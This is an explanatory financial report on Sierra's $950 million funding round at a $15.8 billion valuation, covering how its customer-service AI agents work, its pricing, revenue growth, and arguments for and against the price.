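# Sierra's $950 million funding round at a $15.8 billion valuation

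## The round and the company

Sierra is a San Francisco company that sells AI agents for customer service. These agents are software built on language models that talks with people and acts in a company's systems, for example by issuing a refund. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, founded Sierra in 2023. Its customers are mostly large businesses such as banks, insurers, retailers and telephone companies, which use the agents to handle questions and complaints that would otherwise go to a call centre or support inbox.

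On 4 May 2026, Sierra announced that it was raising $950 million at a valuation of $15.8 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual recurring revenue. Whether that price makes sense depends on how reliable the revenue is, how often Sierra's agents solve customers' problems, how well they handle phone calls, and how easily a rival could take its business.

### The terms of the deal

Sierra's announcement gave the amount, named Tiger Global and GV as the lead investors, and put the valuation at "over $15 billion", but included little other financial detail. Tiger Global is a New York investment firm, and GV is the venture capital arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Quartz (2026), citing a report by the broadcaster CNBC, gave a post-money valuation of $15.8 billion and listed the venture firms Benchmark, Sequoia and Greenoaks among the other participants.

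Sierra's $15.8 billion post-money valuation is the agreed value of the company including the $950 million just invested. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, the agreed value before the investment, of $14.85 billion. Dividing the new money by the post-money valuation shows that the investors bought about 6% of the company, assuming that all of the money went into newly issued shares. The $15.8 billion figure values the rest of the company at the price they paid for that stake.

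Sierra's figure of "over $15 billion" is consistent with the $15.8 billion valuation. It must be the post-money value, because the pre-money value is below $15 billion. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Sierra in the deal, used the same wording.

Tiger Global and GV led the round together. In *Sierra*, its post announcing the investment, GV says it co-led the "Series E", the fifth in the usual lettered sequence of funding rounds. Fenwick also lists both firms. A headline at NeuronFeed, a small news site, credits Tiger Global alone, but the article underneath names both.

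Sierra wrote that it "now has more than $1 billion to invest", meaning money it can spend. Chowdhry (2026), in *Sierra*, mistook this for the total the company had ever raised, and Nicastro (2026), in *Sierra Raises $950M at $15B Valuation, Eyes Transformation Beyond Customer Support*, likewise put Sierra's "total capital" at just over $1 billion. Sierra had already announced $635 million in earlier rounds, so the May round brought the total raised to almost $1.6 billion. If the $950 million left Sierra with more than $1 billion, it had more than $50 million on hand before the round, though the wording gives no upper limit.

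In its announcement, Sierra said little about how it would use the money beyond its ambition to become "the global standard" for companies that want to use AI with their customers. Nicastro lists more specific plans, including work on the core platform, expansion in Europe and Asia, and a push into sales, but these match what Sierra had written about its previous round eight months earlier. According to Quartz, Taylor told CNBC that there was "just a lot of competition" and that Sierra was "trying to invest aggressively so that we can continue to expand our lead". He also said that a stock market listing was "definitely in our future", though not yet.

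SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026) suggests that Sierra might also use the money to replace some of the outside models it runs on with its own, as other well-funded AI start-ups have done to cut running costs. This is the outlet's guess, and Sierra announced no such plan.

### A hundred times revenue

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is a company's current recurring revenue expressed as a yearly rate. A company that takes in $12.5 million a month from continuing customers has an ARR of $150 million. If it has been growing quickly, it will have earned much less than that in the past twelve months. ARR leaves out all costs, so it doesn't measure profit.

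Sierra's revenue multiple, its valuation divided by ARR, was roughly 100. Sierra reported an ARR of "over $150M" on 6 February 2026, and press reports of the May round repeated the $150 million figure, which gives a multiple of 105 at the $15.8 billion valuation. The true multiple on the day of the deal was probably somewhat lower, because the revenue figure was three months old and Sierra was growing fast.

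### Founders and earlier rounds

Taylor and Bavor met at Google, where Taylor helped create Google Maps. Taylor later became chief technology officer of Facebook and then co-chief executive of Salesforce, whose customer-service software now competes with Sierra's. He also chairs the board of OpenAI. Bavor worked at Google for 18 years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*, and ran its virtual reality work and its experimental unit, Google Labs.

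According to Contrary Research, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman showed Taylor early previews of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, and Taylor decided to work on language models. He announced his resignation from Salesforce that November, on the day ChatGPT became public. He and Bavor agreed over lunch to start a company together, though they had no product yet. They left their jobs in early 2023, took a few months off, and then asked business leaders in various industries where the technology could help soonest. Those conversations led them to customer service.

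Sierra was founded before its public launch in early 2024, though some reports, including SiliconANGLE's, give the launch as the founding date. Robison (2024) broke the news of the launch in Fortune on 13 February 2024, in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*. The first customers, according to VentureBeat, included Weight Watchers, the satellite radio company SiriusXM, the speaker maker Sonos and the sandal brand OluKai, and Sierra's agents were already handling hundreds of thousands of conversations a month.

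Sierra then raised money at an increasing pace. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI agent startup Sierra Technologies raises $175M at $4.5B valuation* (2024) covered the second announced round in October 2024. The Edge Malaysia reported that the company had been valued at nearly $1 billion earlier that year. Sierra announced its third round in September 2025.

| Announced | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
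|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $110 million | Benchmark and Sequoia | nearly $1 billion |
| October 2024 | $175 million | Greenoaks | $4.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $350 million | Greenoaks | $10 billion |

The May 2026 round was 1.5 times as large as all of these combined. Sierra also sold a larger share of the company than in either of the two previous rounds. If those valuations were also post-money, the October 2024 investors got just under 4% for their $175 million, and the September 2025 investors got 3.5% for their $350 million. The valuation was still rising, but by a smaller factor each time. It rose by a factor of more than four between the first two rounds in the table, a little over two between the next two, and 1.6 from September 2025 to May 2026. The slowdown ended in November, when Sierra announced another $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation in *Series F (Building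 the digital front door)* (2026).

By the May announcement, Sierra counted more than 40% of the Fortune 50 as customers, or at least 21 of the 50 largest American companies by revenue. Two years earlier it had four "design partners", businesses that tried the product while Sierra was still building it.

### One return, from start to finish

Sierra's product pages describe many parts, and the easiest way to see what they do is to follow a single request through them. Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop types into the chat window that her new boots are too tight and she wants a refund.

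The software first has to work out that she wants to return the item for a refund, not exchange it for a larger size. Sierra breaks an agent's work into separate tasks and gives each to whichever language model does it best, drawing on more than 15 models, according to *Constellation of models*, its post on the system's design. Some come from the leading AI laboratories (Quartz mentions OpenAI and Anthropic), some are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some are proprietary. Where no existing model does a job well enough, Sierra trains one further.

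Next, the agent looks up the order. A language model on its own has no record of this customer's boots, so the agent queries the shop's order system, which returns the date, the item and the price. Engineers call this a tool call. Sierra uses fast models for simple lookups like this because a slow answer spoils a conversation, particularly a spoken one. A different model, one that is good at consistent classification, can check for suspicious behaviour, which matters when customers ask for refunds.

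Then the agent has to apply the shop's rules. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and refunds the original card. The policy is in the reference material that the shop has connected, along with its help pages and frequently asked questions. The instructions for applying it are in what Sierra's *Agent Studio*, the page for the company's main building tool, calls a "journey", a set of building blocks that lay out the goal and limits for one kind of request. According to SiliconANGLE, a predefined workflow is simpler than a new plan for every request, so there are fewer chances for error.

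If the boots qualify, the agent registers the return and starts the refund, using the same kind of connection that it used to find the order. Sierra offers more than 40 ready-made connections to outside systems and lets customers build others for their own software. This ability to act separates an agent from older chatbots, which could recite the returns policy but left the customer to fill in the form. It also makes mistakes more serious, because an agent that misreads the policy can pay out money rather than just give bad information.

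Sierra therefore runs checks, which it calls supervisors, alongside the tasks that give the agent the most freedom to reason and use tools. They enforce the shop's policies and guardrails, which are fixed limits on what the agent may say or do. A supervisor could stop a reply that promised a refund on boots bought 40 days ago. Because supervisors enforce written limits, a gap in the shop's rules could still let a bad refund through.

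The agent won't be able to resolve some requests, such as when it can't find the order or the customer insists that a shop assistant promised her an exception. It can then route the conversation to the shop's staff "with full context", so that she doesn't have to explain about the boots again.

Sierra says it uses many models because their strengths conflict. Models that reason well often perform much worse when they have to reply quickly, and models with a natural conversational style can struggle with a long, dense policy. Splitting the work also gives some protection against outages, because the system can switch to an equivalent model from another supplier if one slows down or starts returning errors. It makes improvement easier too, since Sierra can swap a newer model into one low-risk task without touching the guardrails. However, Sierra has to buy an essential part of its product from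 other companies.

### Building and testing an agent

Each business needs its own setup. Programmers can build it with Agent SDK, a toolkit with prepackaged skills that they combine into workflows. Agent Studio does a similar job for people who don't write code.

Testing an agent is harder than testing ordinary software because a language model can give slightly different replies to the same message, so a single successful trial proves little. Sierra simulates conversations in bulk and scores each against a defined outcome, such as whether the customer with the tight boots got her refund or the customer outside the 30 days was refused one. The company that owns the agent can save these simulations as a suite and run them again before each release, which programmers call regression testing. If the shop extends its returns window for Christmas, the suite should show whether the change has broken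 anything that used to work. However, the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to simulate.

The newest layer is Ghostwriter, an agent that builds other agents. According to *Agents as a Service*, the Sierra post that introduced it, users can upload written procedures, support call transcripts, audio recordings or photographs of a whiteboard, or explain in plain English what the agent should do. Ghostwriter then identifies the main behaviours and edge cases and produces an agent that works by chat, email and voice in more than 30 languages. Afterwards it reviews real conversations for possible improvements, tests changes in an isolated environment and submits them for approval.

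People have the final say over what Ghostwriter builds. According to Sierra's product page for the tool, *Ghostwriter*, the customer's team can see exactly what it has built before any of it goes live. This review matters because Ghostwriter also generates the simulations, so an error about the returns policy could end up in both the agent and the tests meant to catch it.

Sierra said in its May announcement that the department store Nordstrom launched a voice agent in five weeks, the health insurer Cigna went live in eight, and the Singaporean telecoms company Singtel did so in ten.

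### Paying for results

Most business software is sold by the seat, at a fixed yearly price for each employee who has access, whether or not they log in. Cloud computing companies charge by use. Sierra prefers outcome-based pricing, which means charging for each completed result. *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, a Sierra post from December 2024, gives as examples a resolved support conversation, an averted cancellation and an extra sale. Sierra and the customer agree in advance on what counts.

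So Sierra charges the shoe shop a fee when the agent arranges a refund on its own. If a conversation ends unresolved or goes to the shop's staff, Sierra "in most cases" charges nothing.

Sierra doesn't always charge for outcomes. Where an agent only greets callers and directs them to the right department, the company suggests charging by the number of conversations, regardless of the result. It will also combine the two methods in one contract. In *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), Sierra writes that charging for outcomes works only when the software does the job largely by itself and both sides can tell that the software was responsible. Otherwise they end up in "an endless debate" over who deserves the credit. Sierra also concedes that this method is harder to operate, write into contracts and account for.

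Charging per completed task also complicates the meaning of annual recurring revenue (ARR). When a company that charges per seat signs a one-year contract, it knows how much revenue the year will bring. Sierra's revenue from a shoe shop depends on how many customers want to return boots and how many of those returns the agent completes, unless the contract sets a minimum.

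## The investors' case for the price

Sierra's revenue in May 2026 was far too small to justify a $15.8 billion valuation by itself, so the case for the price depends on how much that revenue could grow. Its main advocates are Taylor and Bavor, the co-lead investor GV, and Peter Fenton of Benchmark, which backed Sierra from the start. They argue that companies spend heavily on customer service, that AI agents can now do much of the work, and that large, cautious companies are buying agents quickly. In their view, Sierra can use its early lead to win more of these companies, then sell them agents for more valuable work such as lending and sales.

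All of these advocates gain from a higher valuation. Victor and McLaughlin report in *A Marc Benioff Protégé Has Morphed Into Salesforce's Big Worry* that Fenton is also a friend of Taylor's and that the two brainstormed what Taylor might do after Salesforce. But investors usually see a private company's accounts before they buy, so Sierra's investors probably knew much more about the company than outsiders did.

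### A $400 billion market

Taylor puts the worldwide customer service market at roughly $400 billion a year, according to Quartz, which does not say where the number comes from or what it includes. Most of it is probably labour costs. Contrary Research counts more than 17 million contact centre representatives worldwide and estimates that labour makes up 60% to 80% of a centre's operating costs. Divided among 17 million representatives, $400 billion is about $23,500 each, of which $14,000 to $19,000 would be labour. That is plausible for a workforce spread across rich and poor countries, so Taylor's figure looks reasonable as an estimate of what companies spend on running contact centres.

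Most software companies compete for a customer's technology budget, but Sierra also competes for the money that pays for staff. Contrary Research estimates that an incoming call costs $10 to $20 on average, including wages, overhead and staff turnover. A company could pay Sierra several dollars to resolve that call and still save money.

Sierra and its rivals can't collect the whole $400 billion, though, because companies want agents partly to spend less. In a September 2025 interview, Taylor argued that businesses would pay for an immediate 50% cut in costs, according to TBPN Digest's *Bret Taylor on Sierra's $350M raise, beating incumbent SaaS* (2025). If agents took over half of the work at half its present cost, companies would spend $100 billion a year on them. A 5% share would bring Sierra $5 billion a year, more than 30 times the ARR it had last reported before the deal. An investor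 who thought this likely could consider the $15.8 billion valuation low.

The same interview summary also contains the claim that AI cuts the cost of an interaction from $20 to $0.02. If competition pushed prices down that far, $400 billion of work would cost $400 million. So the investors' case depends on Sierra continuing to base its prices on what a solved problem is worth to the customer, even as the cost of solving it falls.

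### Growth from launch to October 2026

Sierra's growth is the best evidence that companies will pay. GV called Sierra's business metrics "historic", and Fenton told CNBC it was "ridiculous how quickly that happened", as Quartz reported. Sierra says no traditional software company had reached $150 million in ARR as fast.

Sierra announced in November 2025 that it had reached $100 million, seven quarters after its public launch. It reported over $150 million in its *Year two in review* in February 2026, after its first "$50M quarter", and over $400 million in its November 2026 funding announcement. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, provides estimates for some of the dates in between.

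| Date | ARR | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $26 million | Sacra's estimate |
| November 2025 | $100 million | Sierra |
| End of 2025 | $130 million | Sacra's estimate |
| Early February 2026 | over $150 million | Sierra |
| May 2026 | $200 million | Sacra's estimate |
| October 2026 | over $400 million | Sierra |

On these figures, Sierra's ARR doubled about every five and a half months from the end of 2024 to October 2026. It rose by about half between November and early February, but only by about a third between then and May. Anyone who invested in May was therefore betting that growth would stay fast after slowing somewhat.

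That bet proved right, at least on ARR, which doubled again in about five months. Sierra added more than $150 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Sierra 完成 17.5 亿美元 F 轮融资，估值达 300 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

If each month's revenue was a twelfth of the ARR at the time, Sierra had a little over $100 million in revenue in the year before the deal. So a "revenue" figure such as $165 million for the week of the round would make sense only as ARR from some point between February and May.

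Sacra's estimates don't provide much of an independent check, because they closely follow Sierra's announcements where the two overlap. Sierra's funding announcement links the $400 million figure to another Sierra post, *Our customers' ambition is accelerating our growth*. The $200 million figure for May, the closest to the deal, is an outside estimate. If it is right, the investors paid about 79 times ARR, not 105.

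### Large companies are buying

Taylor and Bavor say that some of the world's oldest and most regulated companies are adopting AI the fastest. Sierra's November announcement lists customers including the banks BNY, with roots in 1784, JPMorganChase (1799) and Wells Fargo (1852). This matters for the price because such companies serve enormous numbers of customers, and many people expected them to adopt AI late. In February, Sierra reported that one of the world's largest healthcare companies had gone live seven weeks after starting its project.

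Fenton's explanation is that these industries are afraid of being left behind. He told CNBC that watching and waiting on AI was "a path to extinction", according to Quartz. Fear can lead many companies to sign contracts quickly, but a lower bill or happier customers is a stronger reason to renew them.

Sierra's customer base has also shifted towards very large companies. In November 2025, Sierra said 20% of its customers had more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. The share was one in four by February, and GV put it at more than 30% in May. Sierra had 400 customers in November, according to TBPN Digest's *Bret Taylor on Sierra's 400-customer surge and publishing AI agents* (2025), so about 80 of them were that large. Its $100 million of ARR works out to an average of $250,000 per customer, which is small for a company with billions in revenue, so investors could see a lot of room for those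 contracts to grow.

Sierra's best-known customer figure is its claim to serve more than 40% of the Fortune 50, or at least 21 companies. That shows Sierra can sell to some of America's largest businesses, where a new supplier usually has to satisfy the legal, security and purchasing departments.

Sierra has said "We now work with 40% of the Fortune 50", which doesn't show how much those companies spend or how much of their customer service Sierra's agents handle. "Work with" could cover anything from a trial in one department to an agent that answers every call. The claim would be true if 21 companies each paid the November average of $250,000, contributing about $5 million of ARR, or if they each paid $3 million, contributing $63 million.

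The count is also a poor guide to growth. By November 2026 Sierra was claiming almost half of the Fortune 50, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*. That is 24 companies at most, or no more than three above the minimum in May, while ARR roughly doubled over the same period. Most of the new revenue must have come from existing customers spending more or from companies outside the Fortune 50. (杨 has Sierra serving nearly half of the Fortune 500, which would be about ten times as many companies and looks like a slip.)

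Sierra's claims about its reach among consumers call for even more caution. In November 2025, Sierra wrote that its customers served more than 95% of Black Friday shoppers in the United States. By February, it was claiming that agents built on Sierra "touch over 95% of US shoppers". The first claim could be true if a few giant retailers had signed up, even if hardly any of their shoppers ever interacted with an agent. The second is much stronger, and Sierra gave no evidence for it.

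One objection to this enthusiasm comes from an August 2025 MIT study, which suggested that 95% of corporate AI pilots produce no measurable return. In Sierra's February post, Taylor and Bavor reply that many companies engage in "AI tourism", starting with the technology and then looking for a use. They argue that projects succeed when a company begins with a specific process whose success it can define and measure.

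Customer service fits that description well, since a refund either goes through or it doesn't. This is a reasonable explanation of how Sierra could thrive while most pilots fail. However, the post names only customers that Sierra counts as successes and doesn't give the number of Sierra projects that failed.

### Why an early lead might last

When Sierra launched, Taylor told Fortune (2024) that established software companies had advantages in data, customers and distribution, but that the market had no clear leader. By May 2026, Fenton was calling Sierra "by all measures the winner" in its category, and Taylor said it was "multiples larger than the next biggest".

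Taylor's claim holds up against Decagon, the start-up most like Sierra. Sacra estimates that Decagon, which also sells customer service agents to businesses, had $44 million in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, about a third of Sierra's. But the claim probably fails against Fin, an older customer service software company, formerly called Intercom, that also sells AI agents. Sacra puts Fin's ARR at roughly $400 million in September 2026, growing 27% a year, so Fin was probably well ahead of Sierra in May. Taylor conceded in Sources' *Sierra's revenue flex* in November 2025 that there was "no official leaderboard".

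Sierra's lead is worth paying for only if it makes later sales easier. One way it could do so is through references, since a bank that is nervous about letting software speak to its customers will want to hear from another bank that has tried it. Publishing the revenue figures is also partly a sales tactic. Taylor told Sources that he wanted potential customers and recruits to know Sierra was ahead, because he thought being ahead signalled a good product.

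Sierra's experience is another argument for the price. Taylor and Bavor say that agents can go live within weeks because Sierra combines a customer's knowledge of its industry with its own practice in deploying AI at scale. Once Sierra's engineers have connected an agent to one insurer's claims system, they should find it easier to do the same for the next insurer. GV also argues that the founders have the credibility to win over the largest companies. Their reputations help explain the early sales, but matter less once customers can judge the product for themselves.

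Taylor also thinks the established companies' pricing will hold them back. Most of them charge by the seat, so an agent that replaces service staff also reduces what the customer pays. According to TBPN Digest, he argues that this gives their salespeople a reason to protect the customer's headcount. An established company can remove this obstacle, though, by changing how it charges.

Taylor thinks even a crash could help the leading company. According to Quartz, he expects a significant correction in AI, with a "culling effect" that would leave investment concentrated in a few dominant companies. Sierra had more than $1 billion to spend after the May round, so it could keep hiring and selling while weaker rivals ran short of cash. This is a good reason for Sierra to raise a lot of money before a correction, but a less convincing one for investors to buy shares before it, because the survivors'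 valuations could fall too.

### From support into sales

Finally, GV argues that customer service is only the beginning for Sierra, calling it "the most straightforward entry point" and saying that customers have already moved on to work that brings in revenue. Sierra's February post gives three examples: home searches at the property company Redfin, mortgage applications at Rocket Mortgage, and subscription management at SiriusXM. In the post, Taylor and Bavor argue that the long-term value lies in this kind of work because chief executives care most about growth.

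Sierra's preference for charging by outcome could make the shift to sales very profitable. The most a company will pay for a resolved support call depends on what the call would otherwise cost, usually $10 to $20, while a new loan can earn a lender far more. At hypothetical prices of $5 per resolved call and $100 per completed refinancing, one refinancing would bring in as much revenue as 20 calls. Sales work would also give Sierra access to budgets outside Taylor's $400 billion.

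Sierra would have some advantages in selling this work to existing customers, because its agent is already connected to their systems and already talks to the people they want to sell to. If someone who calls an insurer about a bill also needs more cover, the agent could offer it in the same conversation. Sierra's agents can now take card payments through the payments company Stripe, Stanciuc reports, so they can also complete the purchase.

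In July 2026, two months after the round, Sierra launched Horizon, a product for contacting customers instead of waiting for them to call. According to Sacra, Horizon's agents make calls and send follow-up texts over weeks or months to arrange things like loan refinancing, insurance sales and medical approvals. Sacra thinks this brings Sierra closer to competing with Salesforce in sales software, but that replacing such systems altogether is a distant ambition.

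There is less public evidence for this part of the case than for Sierra's overall growth. Sierra says homebuyers who use Rocket Mortgage's assistant convert "4x faster", but people who choose to talk to a lender's assistant may already be closer to taking out a loan. In its announcements of November 2025, February 2026 and November 2026, Sierra lists sales and lending among the jobs its agents do, but doesn't say how much of its ARR comes from them.

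## The case that the price is too high

An investor could accept almost everything in the case for Sierra and still refuse to pay $15.8 billion. The case against the price is that Sierra's investors paid in May for several years of very fast growth that hadn't happened yet. If Sierra grows more slowly than that, they will earn a poor return even if the company does well.

Most people who worried about AI valuations in 2025 and 2026 were writing about the whole sector. One exception is TechCrunch's *Bret Taylor's Sierra reaches $100M ARR in under two years*, which in November 2025, when Sierra was valued at $10 billion, called 100 times revenue "a hefty valuation despite its exceptionally fast growth". Apart from such remarks, the case against Sierra's price rests on what investors pay for similar companies and how much Sierra would have to earn to be worth its valuation.

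### How other software companies compare

Sierra's investors paid 79 to 105 times ARR in May, depending on the revenue figure used. Listed software companies trade at far lower multiples. Blossom Street Ventures' *SaaS Multiples Index* (2026) tracks 74 of them, including these five, shown as of 21 August 2026.

| Company | What it sells | Revenue multiple | Yearly revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
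| Five9 | call-centre software | 2.2 | 10% |
| HubSpot | marketing and sales software | 3.2 | 20% |
| Salesforce | sales and service software | 4.7 | 13% |
| ServiceNow | workflow software | 9.3 | 24% |
| Shopify | software for online shops | 14.1 | 34% |

HubSpot's revenue over the previous year was $3.4 billion, 17 times Sierra's estimated ARR in May, but its market value was $12 billion. Five9, whose customers run the kind of call centre that Sierra wants to automate, had revenue of $1.2 billion and a market value of $2.4 billion, less than a sixth of Sierra's valuation.

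The index uses a slightly different measure, dividing a company's enterprise value (the value of its shares plus its debt, minus its cash) by its revenue over the past twelve months. Sierra had at least $1 billion in cash after the May round and revenue of a little over $100 million in the year before it. That gives a multiple of about 140, so the usual figure of 100 understates how expensive Sierra was.

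The obvious defence is that none of these companies was growing nearly as fast as Sierra, and fast growth quickly lowers a multiple. If Sierra's valuation stayed at $15.8 billion while its ARR doubled every year from $150 million, the multiple would fall from 105 to 53, then 26, then 13. After three years, it would be a little lower than Shopify's was in August. But Sierra's investors would have made nothing, despite three years of doubling.

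Sierra looks less unusual next to other private AI companies. In *AI Harness' ARR Multiples*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) compared three start-ups at about the time each passed $100 million in ARR. Investors had valued Sierra at 100 times its ARR, compared with 50 times for Harvey and 56 times for Legora, which both make AI tools for lawyers. Growth didn't explain the gap, since the fastest-growing of the three had one of the lower multiples. Tunguz attributes the premium to a company's market position, which means that Sierra's investors were paying extra for a lead they expected to last.

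Decagon, Sierra's closest start-up rival, was at least as expensive relative to revenue. Tunguz puts it at 129 times ARR in January 2026 but calls this an upper bound, because the revenue estimate was three months old. Sacra's later revenue estimate of $44 million would lower the multiple to about 103. Sacra's *Decagon vs Sierra* puts Decagon's valuation before the January round at $1.5 billion, or 43 times revenue. The round roughly tripled that valuation.

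Sierra's price was typical for similar companies in early 2026, but that is weak support for it because the same investors could be overpaying for all of them. Stanciuc reports that Salesforce agreed in June to buy Fin for much less, $3.6 billion, which is nine or ten times Fin's ARR on Sacra's figures. Fin was growing far more slowly than Sierra but had about twice as much revenue.

Private software companies have reached these multiples before. Tunguz wrote about start-ups at 100 times ARR in November 2021, and says the market has now returned to that level with growth about three times as fast. None of the companies is audited, and some of the revenue figures are outsiders' estimates, so he trusts the trends more than the exact numbers. The 2021 prices didn't last. Tiger Global, which co-led Sierra's May round, launched a $12.7 billion venture fund in October 2021 and used it to back hundreds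 of start-ups in under two years. The fund later showed a 20% loss on paper, Woo reports in *Tiger Global Management's $12.7 Billion Venture Fund Records 20% Loss*.

### What the price requires

Suppose an investor in the May round wants to triple their money in five years, a return of about 25% a year. If Sierra issues no more shares, it would have to be worth $47.4 billion by May 2031. At 10 times revenue, slightly more than the market paid for ServiceNow in August, Sierra would need $4.74 billion in ARR.

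Getting there from $150 million means doubling every year for five years, or growing 88% a year from Sacra's estimate of $200 million. Sierra has made a very good start. ARR had passed $400 million by October, and from there it needs to grow about 72% a year for the remaining four years and seven months.

The result depends heavily on the final multiple, which nobody can know in advance.

| Multiple in 2031 | ARR needed to triple the money | Growth needed from $150M in May 2026 | Growth needed from $400M in October 2026 |
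|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $9.48 billion | 129% a year | 100% a year |
| 10 | $4.74 billion | 100% a year | 72% a year |
| 20 | $2.37 billion | 74% a year | 47% a year |

Sierra quadrupled its ARR between November 2025 and October 2026, but 72% a year would be hard to sustain because growth rates usually fall as companies get larger. Suppose Sierra's ARR grows by 160% in the year to October 2027, and the growth rate then halves every year, to 80%, 40%, 20% and 10%. ARR would reach about $3.3 billion by May 2031, roughly HubSpot's current revenue. If Sierra were then valued at 10 times revenue, the May investors would have a little over twice their money.

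But the market probably wouldn't pay 10 times revenue for a company growing at 10% a year. It pays 4.7 times revenue for Salesforce, which is growing slightly faster. At that multiple, Sierra would be worth about $15.6 billion after increasing its October revenue eightfold, and investors who bought in at $15.8 billion five years earlier would have earned nothing.

The assumption that Sierra issues no more shares is already wrong. If the November round sells 5.8% of the company, a May investor who doesn't buy more will own a slightly smaller share, and Sierra will have to be worth about $50 billion for that investor to triple their money. Later rounds and shares issued to employees would raise that valuation further, although the money from those rounds could also help Sierra grow.

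Much of the investors' optimism is already in the price. In the hopeful version of their case, Sierra takes 5% of a $100 billion market, which would give it about the ARR they need to triple their money at 10 times revenue. If the chance of this were one in three and Sierra were otherwise worthless, they would on average only get their money back. To justify the price, they have to think that success on this scale is fairly likely, or that an even bigger success is possible.

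Reaching these targets also depends on keeping existing revenue. In *Living on a Razors Edge* (2026), a post about AI start-ups in general, the investor Ball complains that founders love to show how fast they reached $100 million in ARR, while people say too little about keeping it. He argues that looking after so many customers still takes a lot of staff, and that every few weeks a new AI model can let customers get with a prompt what took months to build. Even so, he asks founders whether they would rather be growing more slowly, and clearly expects them to say no.

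### Fears of a bubble

The broader worry is that AI companies have collectively raised and spent more than their future profits can repay. It grew much more urgent in November 2026, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index fell 10% in a week. This was its steepest weekly fall since 2020 and wiped out more than $4 trillion of market value, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026).

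Croucher's article is about how companies pay for AI infrastructure and doesn't discuss Sierra. It draws on a November report from the European Central Bank, which cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital projects by 2030. Most of the giant cloud companies are now spending more cash than they bring in and borrowing to cover the difference. The bank warns that lenders could lose money even if AI transforms the economy, because companies might build too much too soon.

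Sierra sells software and relies heavily on other companies' models, so it isn't exposed to this the way a data centre builder is. A fall in AI shares would hurt it mainly by lowering what investors will pay for its future growth. Higher interest rates have the same effect. Croucher notes that the yield on ten-year US government bonds was close to 5% and that the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. At 5%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today, compared with $82 at 2%. Higher rates affect Sierra more than most companies because nearly all the profit that could justify its price is years away.

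Investors had been nervous for weeks by then. AI shares dropped in early October after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). At the end of the month, OpenAI cut its fundraising target (Ma, 2026, *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*), and its round then came in well short of $30 billion (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*).

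Investors still put money into smaller private companies. Hof (2026), in *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes*, describes venture capitalists making large AI investments in the same October week that listed AI shares fell sharply. Palazzolo, in *Applied Intuition Fields Offers at $30 Billion Valuation*, refers to the "nosebleed valuations" of AI laboratories such as OpenAI and says a growing number of start-ups selling AI applications are now worth $20 billion or more. Sierra joined that group in November.

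Taylor himself thinks investors have backed too many AI companies, and he expects a correction and a "culling effect". Investors put more than $24 billion into start-ups that make AI agents in 2025, according to Axios (2026).

Reports differ on the timing of the correction. Quartz puts it "before the decade's midpoint", which can't be right if it means 2025, since the article appeared in May 2026. A summary of a TechCrunch report puts it within two years, or by about May 2028, which at least makes sense as a forecast. Neither account quotes Taylor on the date. If the second is right, the correction would come well before the May investors' five years were up.

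Taylor's forecast also promotes Sierra, because he considers it one of the companies that will survive. There is some precedent for a technology surviving a crash that ruins many of the companies selling it. Croucher cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond on the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when heavy spending on networks ended in a wave of bankruptcies. The networks proved useful once demand caught up, but by then many of the companies that had built them were gone.

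Even if a company survives a crash, though, its share price can still fall. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported in November that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, but its shares fell 23% in a week. They fell partly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had quit over a personal scandal, and they soared when the board reinstated him. But the Nasdaq fell too, so investors were also marking down companies without a scandal.

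Sierra's valuation could fall much further than Nvidia's if investors change their minds. At Shopify's multiple of 14, Sierra would need about $1.1 billion of ARR to be worth $15.8 billion, nearly three times what it had in October. If a correction came in 2027, Sierra could be worth less than its investors paid even if it were winning its market and its rivals were shutting down.

Croucher quotes the technology analyst Dan Ives, who called November's fall "panic driven" and said that selling was a mistake. In *State of Markets II*, David George of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz writes that investors who doubted that loss-making technology companies would ever earn high profits missed the main opportunity of the last decade (George, 2026). That is a fair warning against dismissing Sierra because it looks expensive, but companies that grew into their valuations are easier to remember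 than the ones in Tiger Global's 2021 fund that didn't.

### The $30 billion round

On 23 November 2026, the Monday after the Nasdaq's fall, Sierra announced it was raising $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation. Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. Benchmark, Sequoia, GV and Tiger Global also took part, so every investor that had led an earlier round was putting in more money.

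Sierra wrote "We're raising", so the deal may not have closed. It also didn't say whether the $30 billion includes the new money. 杨 calls it a post-money valuation and describes the round as complete. If 杨 is right, the investors are buying 5.8% of the company, about the same share as in May.

It would also make Sierra's pre-money valuation $28.25 billion, about 1.8 times May's post-money figure. The May investors' $950 million would be worth roughly $1.7 billion after less than seven months, ignoring any shares issued in between. If $30 billion is the pre-money figure, the multiple is 1.9. Either way, the gain is on paper, since the investors still hold the shares.

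The rise in Sierra's valuation since May is the best reply to the critics so far, because revenue growth can account for all of it. With ARR of over $400 million, Sierra is now valued at no more than about 75 times ARR, compared with 79 times in May on Sacra's estimate or 105 times on Sierra's last published figure. Investors paid almost twice as much for the company but slightly less per dollar of revenue, whereas in a pure bubble the multiple would have risen.

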